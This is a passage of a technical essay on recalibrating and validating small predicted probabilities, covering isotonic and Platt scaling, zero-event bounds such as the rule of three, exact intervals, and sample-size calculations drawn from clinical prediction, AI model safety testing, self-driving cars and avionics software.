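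Isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives all the cases on a step the same probability and discards the model's ranking of them. *Calibration in Context* (2026) draws straight lines between the middles of the steps to preserve more of that ranking. A similar method, centred isotonic regression, did better than ordinary isotonic regression in *CalArena*. But if the lowest step is at zero, cases below its middle may still get a probability of zero.

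*CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt scaling. Binning often made forecasts worse. On the largest set of yes-or-no problems, no method consistently improved the forecasts.

This is good evidence about recalibration in general but weak evidence about small probabilities, because Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by Brier score, which errors there barely affect. Quadratic scaling seems especially risky at small probabilities. If the squared term has a coefficient of 0.07 and the linear term a coefficient of 1, smaller forecasts get larger corrected probabilities below a forecast of about 0.0008.

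### What the guarantees are worth

Isotonic regression makes the calibration error exactly zero on the data used to fit it, so only new data can show whether it worked. In their 2025 paper, Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on the error in new data. With n cases for recalibration, the Cutoff Calibration Error (the largest total error over any interval of forecasts) is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

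with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, but nothing about the shape of the model's errors.

Platt scaling has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common forecasts, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no curve it can fit matches the true frequencies. The same happens in the four-group example above, where a thousand times as many cases would make the lowest forecast more precise but leave it at 0.00013.

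Even so, the guarantee gives little reason to prefer isotonic regression for small probabilities. With a million cases and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error is 0.035. In the million-case example, a forecaster who always says zero has an error of 0.003, so the guarantee does not rule out forecasts that bad. Lowering the limit to 0.003 would take about 140 million cases.

Rossellini and colleagues also propose a safer form of Platt scaling. It measures the Cutoff Calibration Error after the fit and, if the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, gives every case the overall event rate instead. They suggest a tolerance of about 0.022 for a million cases, so a tenfold error in small probabilities would pass the check.

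Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove what they believe is the first such limit on the expected calibration error of isotonic regression. They show that a staircase fitted to n outcomes has at most about 0.88 n^(2/3) steps, or about 8,800 for a million cases. This leaves enough cases per step for the averages to become accurate as n grows. But the limit on the error shrinks slightly more slowly than n^(−1/6), so halving it takes more than 64 times as much data. This makes it even less useful than the 2025 result for checking small probabilities.

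### Recalibrating for one decision threshold

If a model serves a single decision, its forecasts mainly need to be right near the threshold. Mishra and colleagues developed two versions of Platt scaling for this purpose. The weighted version gives each case a weight of

w = exp(−(o − R)² / λ),

where R is the threshold and o is the smoothed event rate among cases with similar forecasts. Cases near the threshold therefore have the most influence on the line. A smaller λ focuses the fit more narrowly, and cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest) chooses its value. In another form, all cases within a chosen range of risks get nearly full weight and the others get a lower one.

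The constrained version weights all cases equally but allows only lines whose net benefit at the threshold is within one standard error of the highest possible. It finds that maximum by trying every cut-off on the original scores, then chooses the best-fitting of the allowed lines.

Mishra and colleagues tested both versions in simulations with a threshold of 30%. The table shows the net benefit after recalibration on 5,000 cases, scaled so that a perfect model scores 1.

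| Original forecasts | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.524 |
| Too high near the threshold, too low elsewhere | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.488 |
| Too high everywhere | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

The new methods helped most when the error near the threshold was in the opposite direction from the error elsewhere. With only 500 cases, the weighted version was hardly better than Platt scaling.

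The results on real data are much less certain. Among 538 Black men in a US heart study, a standard risk score predicted an average ten-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% had an event. At the 7.5% threshold for statins, the estimated net benefit was 0.165 after Platt scaling, 0.211 with the constrained version and 0.295 with the weighted one. With only about 38 events, the 95% confidence interval for the weighted version runs from 0.013 to 0.577, which is too wide to show that it is better than the others. In the whole group of 4,830 participants, ordinary Platt scaling came close to the maximum net benefit.

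Both methods make the probabilities less accurate elsewhere on the scale. This does not harm the decision they target, but it makes the new probabilities unsuitable for a user with a different threshold or for telling patients their risk. The weighted version also uses less of the data. In the heart example, the average weight was 70%, as if nearly a third of the men had not taken part.

The weights would need changing for very small thresholds, because they depend on absolute differences in risk. With R = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the smallest λ that Mishra and colleagues illustrate, a case with a risk of 0.01 gets 99% of the full weight and one with a risk of 0.1 still gets 38%. Measuring these differences in log-odds would probably work better.

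*Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines* (Russell, 2020) instead lets the line bend once, at the original score where the observed event rate equals the threshold. In simulations similar to the first row of the table but with 500 cases, this raised the net benefit from 0.433 to 0.509, compared with 0.450 for Platt scaling. In two other simulations, with a threshold of 7.5%, the model underestimated very low risks and overestimated the rest. There, Platt scaling gave almost no improvement, and the bent line raised the net benefit by only about 0.01.

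In principle, a line with a bend works well for small probabilities. In the four-group example, a line that bends at 0.01 fits all four groups exactly. But fitting the part below the bend requires events in that range, and when there were none, Russell went back to the straight line.

### Labelling a sample of low-scoring cases

Finding out whether a case was an event can take a lot of work, for instance if a doctor has to do a biopsy or a reviewer has to read a long conversation. Checking only the high-scoring cases gives no information about the low-scoring ones. It is better to check a random sample of the low-scoring cases too, and to weight each checked case by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that a case with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten cases. The weighted count of events is right on average, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

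The weights can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose a model gives 100,000 cases a probability of 0.001 and another 900,000 a probability of 0.0001. If the model is right, the groups contain about 100 and 90 events, or 190 in total. An analyst who can label only 11,000 cases picks 10,000 from the higher group, with a weight of 10 each, and 1,000 from the lower group, with a weight of 900 each.

The sample should contain about 10 events from the higher group and 0.1 from the lower one. About 90% of samples contain no events from the lower group and give an estimated total of around 100. Most of the remaining samples contain one, which raises the estimate to around 1,000. The estimates average 190, but hardly any are close to that. Wrongly labelling one harmless case from the lower group as an event would also add 900 to the total.

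The variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of the weights of all the events in the population. Here that is 100 × 10 + 90 × 900 = 82,000, which gives a standard deviation of 286. The lower group accounts for almost all of the variance. Dividing the labels in proportion to each group's size times the square root of its event rate minimizes the variance. That means checking about 2,860 cases from the higher group and 8,140 from the lower one. The weights become 35 and 111, and the standard deviation falls to 116 with the same number of labels.

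The best division of labels among the groups depends on the event rates the analyst is trying to estimate. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) discusses this kind of sampling for measuring how well a classifier finds rare categories, and notes that these classifiers are often poorly calibrated. If the analyst plans the sample from forecasts that are too low, the lowest group will get too few labels. Setting a minimum chance of selection limits the damage because it limits the largest weight.

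The recalibration should use the same weights, multiplying each case's contribution to the log score by its weight. But a single heavily weighted event can then pull the whole line towards it. A common measure of the effective number of observations is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, ten events with a weight of 10 each and one with a weight of 900 count as only about 1.2 equally weighted events.

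### When the base rate or the population changes

Berta, Bach and Jordan point out that recalibration assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to fit it. If only the base rate changes, changing the intercept is enough, and this requires only an estimate of the new base rate. This adjustment multiplies the odds by a constant, so it cannot fix an isotonic forecast of exactly zero.

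A new kind of event is harder to correct for. If the model gives most of these events low scores, its small forecasts will be far too low while its large ones may still be right, so no single correction factor will work for both. Mishra and colleagues advise against recalibrating every miscalibrated model automatically, because the error may come from a problem that someone could fix directly, such as faulty measurement.

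A correction can also be updated as new cases arrive. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) compared corrections fitted once, corrections refitted to a window of recent cases, and corrections updated continually. Continually updated forms of Platt scaling and beta calibration, with an extra step to track recent errors, did best across its experiments. But when events are rare, frequent updates rely on very few of them. If 1 case in 10,000 is an event, a window of 100,000 cases contains about 10 events, and the estimated rate will typically be off by about a third by chance. A longer window reduces this noise but takes longer to reflect a real change.

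## How many cases does a claim about one small rate need?

The simplest claim about a small probability concerns a single rate, such as how often an operation injures a major blood vessel or how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. Showing that such a rate is below some limit takes far fewer cases than measuring it, but it still takes thousands if the limit is 1 in 1,000.

### When no event has occurred

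A test without events does not prove that the rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible. If each case independently has a probability p of being an event, the chance that n cases contain no events is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n independent cases produces an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With any higher rate, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. For 20 patients it gives 15%, where the exact formula gives 14%, and it becomes more accurate as n grows.

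Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. Eypasch and colleagues therefore thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice on the strength of a single series.

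Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean cases a claim requires. It takes 2,995 clean cases to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to rule out a rate above 1 in a million.

A system's true rate must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 takes 299 clean cases, and *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true rate of 1 in 200 would pass only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a system needs a true rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

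A tester can allow for one event by planning a longer test, but has to choose the length in advance. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the longer test needs about 4,700 cases. If the tester plans 2,995 cases and extends the test to 4,700 whenever exactly one event occurs, a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after every event is worse, because any system that sometimes works will eventually have a long enough run without an event. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an AI agent, notes that the rule's 95% confidence is only approximate if the developer applies it after every conversation.

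### Measuring a rate

When events are rare and independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. An estimate based on x events therefore has a relative standard error of about 1/√x, however many cases it took to find them. For a 95% interval that extends a fraction δ either side of the estimate, the required number of events is

x = (1.96/δ)².

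Estimating a rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 events. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means nearly a million cases, about 32 times as many as it takes to rule out a higher rate with a test in which no events occur. The table gives the number of cases for both kinds of claim, at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Events | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below this limit | 0 | 2,995 | 30,000 | 3 million |
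| The rate is below this limit | 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| This is the rate, to within about 50% | 15 | 15,000 | 150,000 | 15 million |
| This is the rate, to within 20% | 96 | 96,000 | 960,000 | 96 million |
| This is the rate, to within 10% | 384 | 380,000 | 3.8 million | 380 million |

The 50% row is only a rough guide, because intervals based on few events are lopsided. With 15 events, the exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. With 96 events, it runs from 19% below to 22% above. All these numbers are for one rate. Validating a whole model takes more events, because its forecasts differ from case to case.

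### Why the usual error bars fail

The usual 95% interval for a rate relies on a normal approximation:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of events. If there are no events, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if the test had proved that the event cannot happen.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined this formula because researchers often use it to put error bars on tests of language models. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

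The formula does much worse for small rates. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 cases, there is a 37% chance of no events, in which case the interval misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The result is the same with 10,000 cases and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, because the expected number of events is still one. A test with thousands of questions, the size for which Bowyer and colleagues consider the formula appropriate, can still be far too small for rare events.

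The exact alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed number of events or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of that number or more. If the cases are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With no events in n cases, it runs from 0 to about 3.7/n. The upper limit is higher than the rule of three's 3/n because the interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, while the rule of three allows the full 5% on one side.

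*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses using the interval to bound how often a language model gives harmful answers. It objects that the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer turns up, which can take an enormous number of samples. That is a drawback when trying to prove that a model is unsafe, but it does not affect the upper limit.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, another approximation, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Their simulations support this for accuracies spread over the whole scale, but the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often when events are rare. If a large test would contain 0.17 events on average, it has a 16% chance of containing at least one, and whenever it does, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is above the true rate. For a safety claim about a rare event,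 the extra width of the exact Clopper-Pearson interval seems worth accepting.

### How much the prior decides

The probability that the rate is below a confidence bound depends on both the test results and how plausible different rates were before the test, so the bound alone does not give that probability. A Bayesian analysis describes the plausibility of different rates before the test with a prior distribution, then updates it with the results. The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b cases. After r events in n cases, the parameters become a + r and b + n − r.

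An extra half event in the prior makes no practical difference when the data contain hundreds of events, but it can matter a lot when they contain none. A uniform prior (a = b = 1) then gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard choice for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge, gives about 1.9/n.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should base the prior on what they already know. A uniform prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which is absurd for a serious drug reaction. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior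 with that average and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The upper bound then falls to 0.11%, and the expected risk to 0.022%.

This result depends far more on the prior than on the patients. The expected risk falls to about a seventh of the old agent's, even though 167 patients given the old agent would have had a 78% chance of no reactions. It falls this far because the fitted prior, with a = 0.042, implies a probability of about 66% that the new agent's risk is below one in a million. The two judgements that Winkler and colleagues started from don't require this. Anyone who uses an informative prior for a test in which no events occurred should check what it implies about extremely small rates.

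Their stronger argument against routinely using the upper bound as an estimate is that a cautiously high false positive rate can understate the danger to a patient. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate is set at the rule of three's upper bound, 3/13,000, the probability that she had the disorder is about 2%. With their own estimate of 1 in 14,000, it is 5%, and with a rate of zero, it is 100%.

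Adding up several upper bounds also exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If none of ten possible complications occurs in 1,000 operations, the upper bound for each is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But the number of operations with any of the ten complications is also zero out of 1,000, so the upper bound for the risk of at least one is still 0.3%.

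The 95% level is a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead derives the required evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The developer should then release it only if the clean result is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes at least 4,603 clean cases, about 50% more than the rule of three requires.

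### Related cases

All the numbers so far assume that the cases are independent. When they come in groups of similar cases, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts and rewords each to make 30 versions. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 prompts are worth about 7,700 independent ones, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,600. If all versions of a prompt always succeed or fail together, they are worth 1,000, and the limit is about 1 in 330.

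If a test records no events, every outcome is the same, so the tester can't estimate ρ from it and has to assume a value or take one from other data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, the standard adjustment for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true value as often as they should.

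Banks face this problem with loans to very safe borrowers. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, consider 800 borrowers who all repaid during the year, with 100 in the best rating grade, A, 400 in B and 300 in C. Based on the borrowers in A alone, the 95% upper bound on A's default rate is 2.95%. But if the ratings are in the right order, A's true default rate is no higher than the rate in the other grades, so all 800 borrowers count as evidence about it and the bound falls to 0.37%. The bound for B, which can use only the 700 borrowers in B and C, is 0.43%, and the bound for C is 0.99%. The method depends on the ratings being in the right order, which a year without defaults cannot confirm.

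Defaults tend to occur together because a recession affects many borrowers at once. Pluto and Tasche model this with a common economic factor that gives any two borrowers' asset values a correlation of 12%, the minimum for corporate loans under the Basel II banking rules. The bound for A then rises from 0.37% to 1.31%, as if the bank had only about 230 independent borrowers. Observing more years would help more than adding borrowers in the same year, because those borrowers all share the same economy.

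### Test cases unlike those met in use

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for cases like those tested. Suppose that 1% of the requests to a chatbot are in languages that the test left out. After 30,000 cases without a failure, the bound for the other 99% is 1 in 10,000, but the chatbot might fail on every request in the missing languages. The overall failure rate could therefore be slightly above 1%, about a hundred times the bound.

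To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 without further assumptions, the tester needs evidence about every kind of request that makes up more than 1 in 10,000 of the total, so more cases of the same kind would not help. The evidence can also go out of date. *Bellman Language Models* advises restarting the count when the mix of tasks changes, and a substantial change to the system is an equally good reason to restart.

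### Labelling errors

Even rare mistakes in labeling which cases were events can badly distort an estimate of a small rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and reviewers recognize every event but wrongly label 1 in 1,000 non-events as events. A million cases then contain 100 real events and about 1,000 false ones, so the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

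Reviewers could subtract the expected number of false events, but to estimate the true rate to within 20%, they would have to know their error rate to within 2%. That would take about 9,600 labelling errors, which they could find only by checking the labels of 9.6 million non-events. In practice, reviewers can learn little about a true rate from counting labels if it is below the labelling error rate.

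The easiest way to lower this floor is to recheck every case labelled as an event, of which there are only about 1,100 in the example. A more careful review could remove most of the false ones. But it would not find events that reviewers had labelled as harmless, and these matter most for a claim of safety. If reviewers miss half of all events, finding no events in 30,000 cases rules out only rates above 1 in 5,000.

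### Miles of driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but human drivers would be expected to cause only 0.014 deaths over that distance. The table gives the required distances for deaths and for two more common outcomes. The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, if they really are 20% safer.

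| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. But the time depends on the size of the fleet, and 10,000 cars could cover 11 billion miles in about five years. It also depends on how much safer the cars are. By the same formula, detecting a 5% reduction in the death rate takes 215 billion miles, while detecting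 a 50% reduction takes about 1.1 billion.

Injuries and crashes are easier to study because they are more common, but the records are less reliable. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true crash rate is 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A test fleet that records every crash could therefore look twice as dangerous as human drivers when it is equally safe.

These calculations ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes a later Bayesian analysis that estimates how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from designing and checking the car. The post presents this as more realistic, but says strong claims are still hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

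### Life-critical software

Aircraft control systems have to meet even stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long to show that the system meets the limit.

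Testing faster than real time saves much time only when inputs normally arrive far apart. A program that receives one input a day and processes each in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save. Someone also has to judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

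Butler and Finelli also examined attempts to predict reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Any such extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

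Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion, so testing each version separately would be enough. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

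Those programs failed often enough for the shared failures to show up. With more reliable programs, even a very long test could miss them. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of finding no shared failure.

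Separate tests of a system's components provide much weaker evidence if their failures can't be assumed to be independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 for systems with backup components. Suppose a system fails only if both of its components fail, and each has passed 1,000 tests. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rule-of-three bounds gives about 9 in a million. If the failures may be related in any way, the bound is 3/2,000, or 1,500 in a million, the same as for 2,000 clean tests of the whole system.

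## How many events does a check of a whole model need?

The usual advice on checking a whole model comes from medicine, where researchers test finished risk models on new patients (external validation). They recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events for summary measures such as the observed-to-expected ratio. For a calibration curve, a reliability diagram with a smooth line instead of bins, they recommend at least 200 of each. These numbers can be far too small to check a model's lowest forecasts.

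### Where the rules of thumb come from

Vergouwe and others proposed the first rule in 2005, and Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) describe the reasoning behind it in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. Vergouwe's group calculated how many cases give an 80% chance of detecting that a model's performance differs from a chosen value, for instance by 0.1 in the AUC. Detecting such a large difference is much easier than measuring calibration precisely.

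Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, reached a similar number by a different method. They used six models that predict cardiovascular disease or diabetes over ten years, and the records of more than 2 million British patients. They drew samples with between 5 and 1,000 events, 10,000 of each size, and compared the results with those from the full data. With 50 events, the average calibration slope was within 2% of the true value. But the slopes in single samples varied much more than the average, and the confidence intervals for the AUC became reliable only at around 200 events. They therefore recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Simulations by Van Calster and others (2016) supported the minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for calibration curves.

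Even 1,000 events were not always enough for a calibration curve. In the full data, one of the models for women gave forecasts that were too high at the upper end of the scale, and the samples with 1,000 events still understated this error. For three of the six models, 100 events were enough. The base rates were between 2.7% and 5.4%, so these results provide little evidence about probabilities below 1 in 100.

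Many studies do not meet even these rules. Collins and colleagues cite a review in which just under half of external validations had fewer than 100 events. In the most extreme case they found, the data contained only one event, and the researchers reported an AUC of 1.00 with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

### Why 100 or 200 events can be too few

A check's precision also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, varied this spread in simulations, along with the base rate and the number of events. The spread mattered most for the calibration slope, because a line's slope is hard to estimate from points that lie close together. When the log-odds of the forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the 95% interval for the slope was more than 1 wide, even with about 500 events. With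 a standard deviation of 1 and a rare outcome, 100 events gave an interval about 0.4 wide, for example from 0.8 to 1.2.

They also examined a real model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. The table shows the average width of the 95% intervals at two sample sizes, assuming the model is well calibrated.

| Measure | 100 events | 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 |
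| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 |

An interval of 0.2 for the slope would take 531 events, while an interval of 0.1 for the AUC would take only 85. A study that follows the 100-event rule may therefore measure a model's ranking well but its calibration badly.

To show how misleading a small sample can be, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each validation had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated, and the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Yet at forecasts between 0 and 0.05, the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 0.3. Someone who saw only one of the higher curves could have concluded that the model greatly underestimated the risk for the patients it rated safest.

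With 200 events, the curves still differed by 0.15 to 0.2 in most places. With 408 events among 949 patients, they differed by 0.05 to 0.15, which Riley and his co-authors consider reasonably precise. That precision is adequate for an outcome that affects 43% of patients, but it would be inadequate for small probabilities, since a difference of 0.05 is 50 times a forecast of 0.001.

### Calculating the sample for a particular model

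*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaces the rules of thumb with four sample size calculations, one each for the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the AUC and the net benefit at a decision threshold. For each measure, the researcher chooses how wide the confidence interval may be and calculates the sample size needed to achieve that width. The largest of the four results is the minimum sample size.

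For the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases is

n = (1 − π) / (π × SE²),

where π is the base rate and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. An interval about 0.2 wide, from 0.9 to 1.1, requires an SE of 0.051. At a base rate of 0.5, this takes 385 people. At a base rate of 0.001, it takes about 384,000, the same as measuring a single rate of that size to within 10%.

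The calculation for the slope assumes that the model is calibrated, and is equivalent to

n = 1 / (SE² × W × V),

where SE is now the target standard error of the slope, W is the average of p(1 − p) over all forecasts p, and V is the variance of their log-odds when each case has a weight of p(1 − p). If all the forecasts are small, n × W is close to the number of events, so the study needs about 1/(SE² × V) events. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 then takes about 384 events if V is 1, and about 1,500 if V is 0.25.

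Their worked example is a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, with a base rate of 1.8%:

| Measure | Target 95% interval | People | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.62 to 1.62 | 909 | 16 |
| AUC | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 8%, as a share of its maximum | 0.24 to 0.44 | 6,443 | 116 |
| Calibration slope | 0.9 to 1.1 | 9,835 | 177 |

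The study would therefore need at least 9,835 people. That number depends heavily on the assumed spread of the forecasts. When Riley and his co-authors read the spread off a published graph and assumed a normal distribution, the number needed for the slope fell to 4,555, because that distribution was too wide and implied a base rate of 5%. They suggest a pilot study if nobody knows the distribution. The AUC calculation originally meant trying different sample sizes by computer, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a direct formula with the same results.

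The target for the observed-to-expected ratio in this example is very loose. Riley and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a ratio of 1.62 would mean an absolute difference of only 0.011 between the observed and expected event rates. At a base rate of 0.001, the same absolute difference would allow a ratio of about 12. The formula would require only about 620 people, and more likely than not none of them would have the event. For small probabilities, researchers should set the target as a ratio. If they can accept an interval from half to twice the estimate, they need about 8 events, or 8,000 people at a base rate of 0.001.

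Absolute targets cause similar trouble for flags. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, and generally suggest intervals no wider than 0.1. Suppose the base rate is 0.001, the sensitivity is 80% and the positive predictive value is 2%. Estimating the sensitivity to that precision takes about 246,000 people. The formula gives only about 750 for the positive predictive value, but an interval of 5 percentage points either side of 2% is almost worthless. Estimating it to within a fifth of its value would take about 118,000 people.

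### Checking one band of forecasts

A sample large enough for these summary measures may still contain too few events in the range that matters for a decision. Riley and colleagues advise that the calibration curve should be precise at least around plausible decision thresholds. They suggest simulating 100 or 200 validations of the planned size and drawing all the curves on one plot to see how much they vary. For rare events, the plot should have logarithmic axes.

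For a single band, an analyst can work out the sample size from a count of events alone. Suppose the forecasts in a band are all about 0.001, and the analyst wants to know whether the true risk is 0.002. With 15,000 cases in the band, the forecasts imply 15 events. The chance of seeing 24 or more is only 2% if the forecasts are right, but 89% if the true risk is 0.002. Detecting a twofold underestimate with about 90% power therefore takes about 15 expected events. If the band holds 5% of the people in the study, the whole study needs 300,000 people.

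The table gives the numbers for other errors, again for forecasts of 0.001, with 90% power and at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast as too low.

| True risk | Expected events in the band | Cases in the band | Whole study, if the band holds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 530 | 11,000 |
| 0.003 | 4.7 | 4,700 | 95,000 |
| 0.002 | 15 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.0015 | 52 | 52,000 | 1 million |
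| 0.0012 | 290 | 290,000 | 5.8 million |

Overestimates are harder to detect than underestimates of the same ratio. If the true risk is half the forecast, the analyst again has to distinguish about 15 events from about 30, but now the higher number is the one forecast. This takes about 32,000 cases in the band.

A sample large enough to check a whole model may contain few events among people with low forecasts, as the heart valve study shows. If the log-odds of the study's forecasts roughly follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Riley and his co-authors give, about a fifth of the 9,835 people have forecasts between 0.0005 and 0.002, which imply only about two events in that group. The study would have a 90% chance of detecting an error there only if the true risk were more than four times the forecast. This limitation is harmless for a decision at the 8% threshold,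 but a programme with a threshold of 0.002 would need a much larger study.

If forecasts cost much less than following people up, researchers can save money by running the model on 300,000 people and following up only the 15,000 in the band. The observed-to-expected ratio in the band would still be valid, but they couldn't use it to check the rest of the scale.

### Allowing for uncertainty about the model

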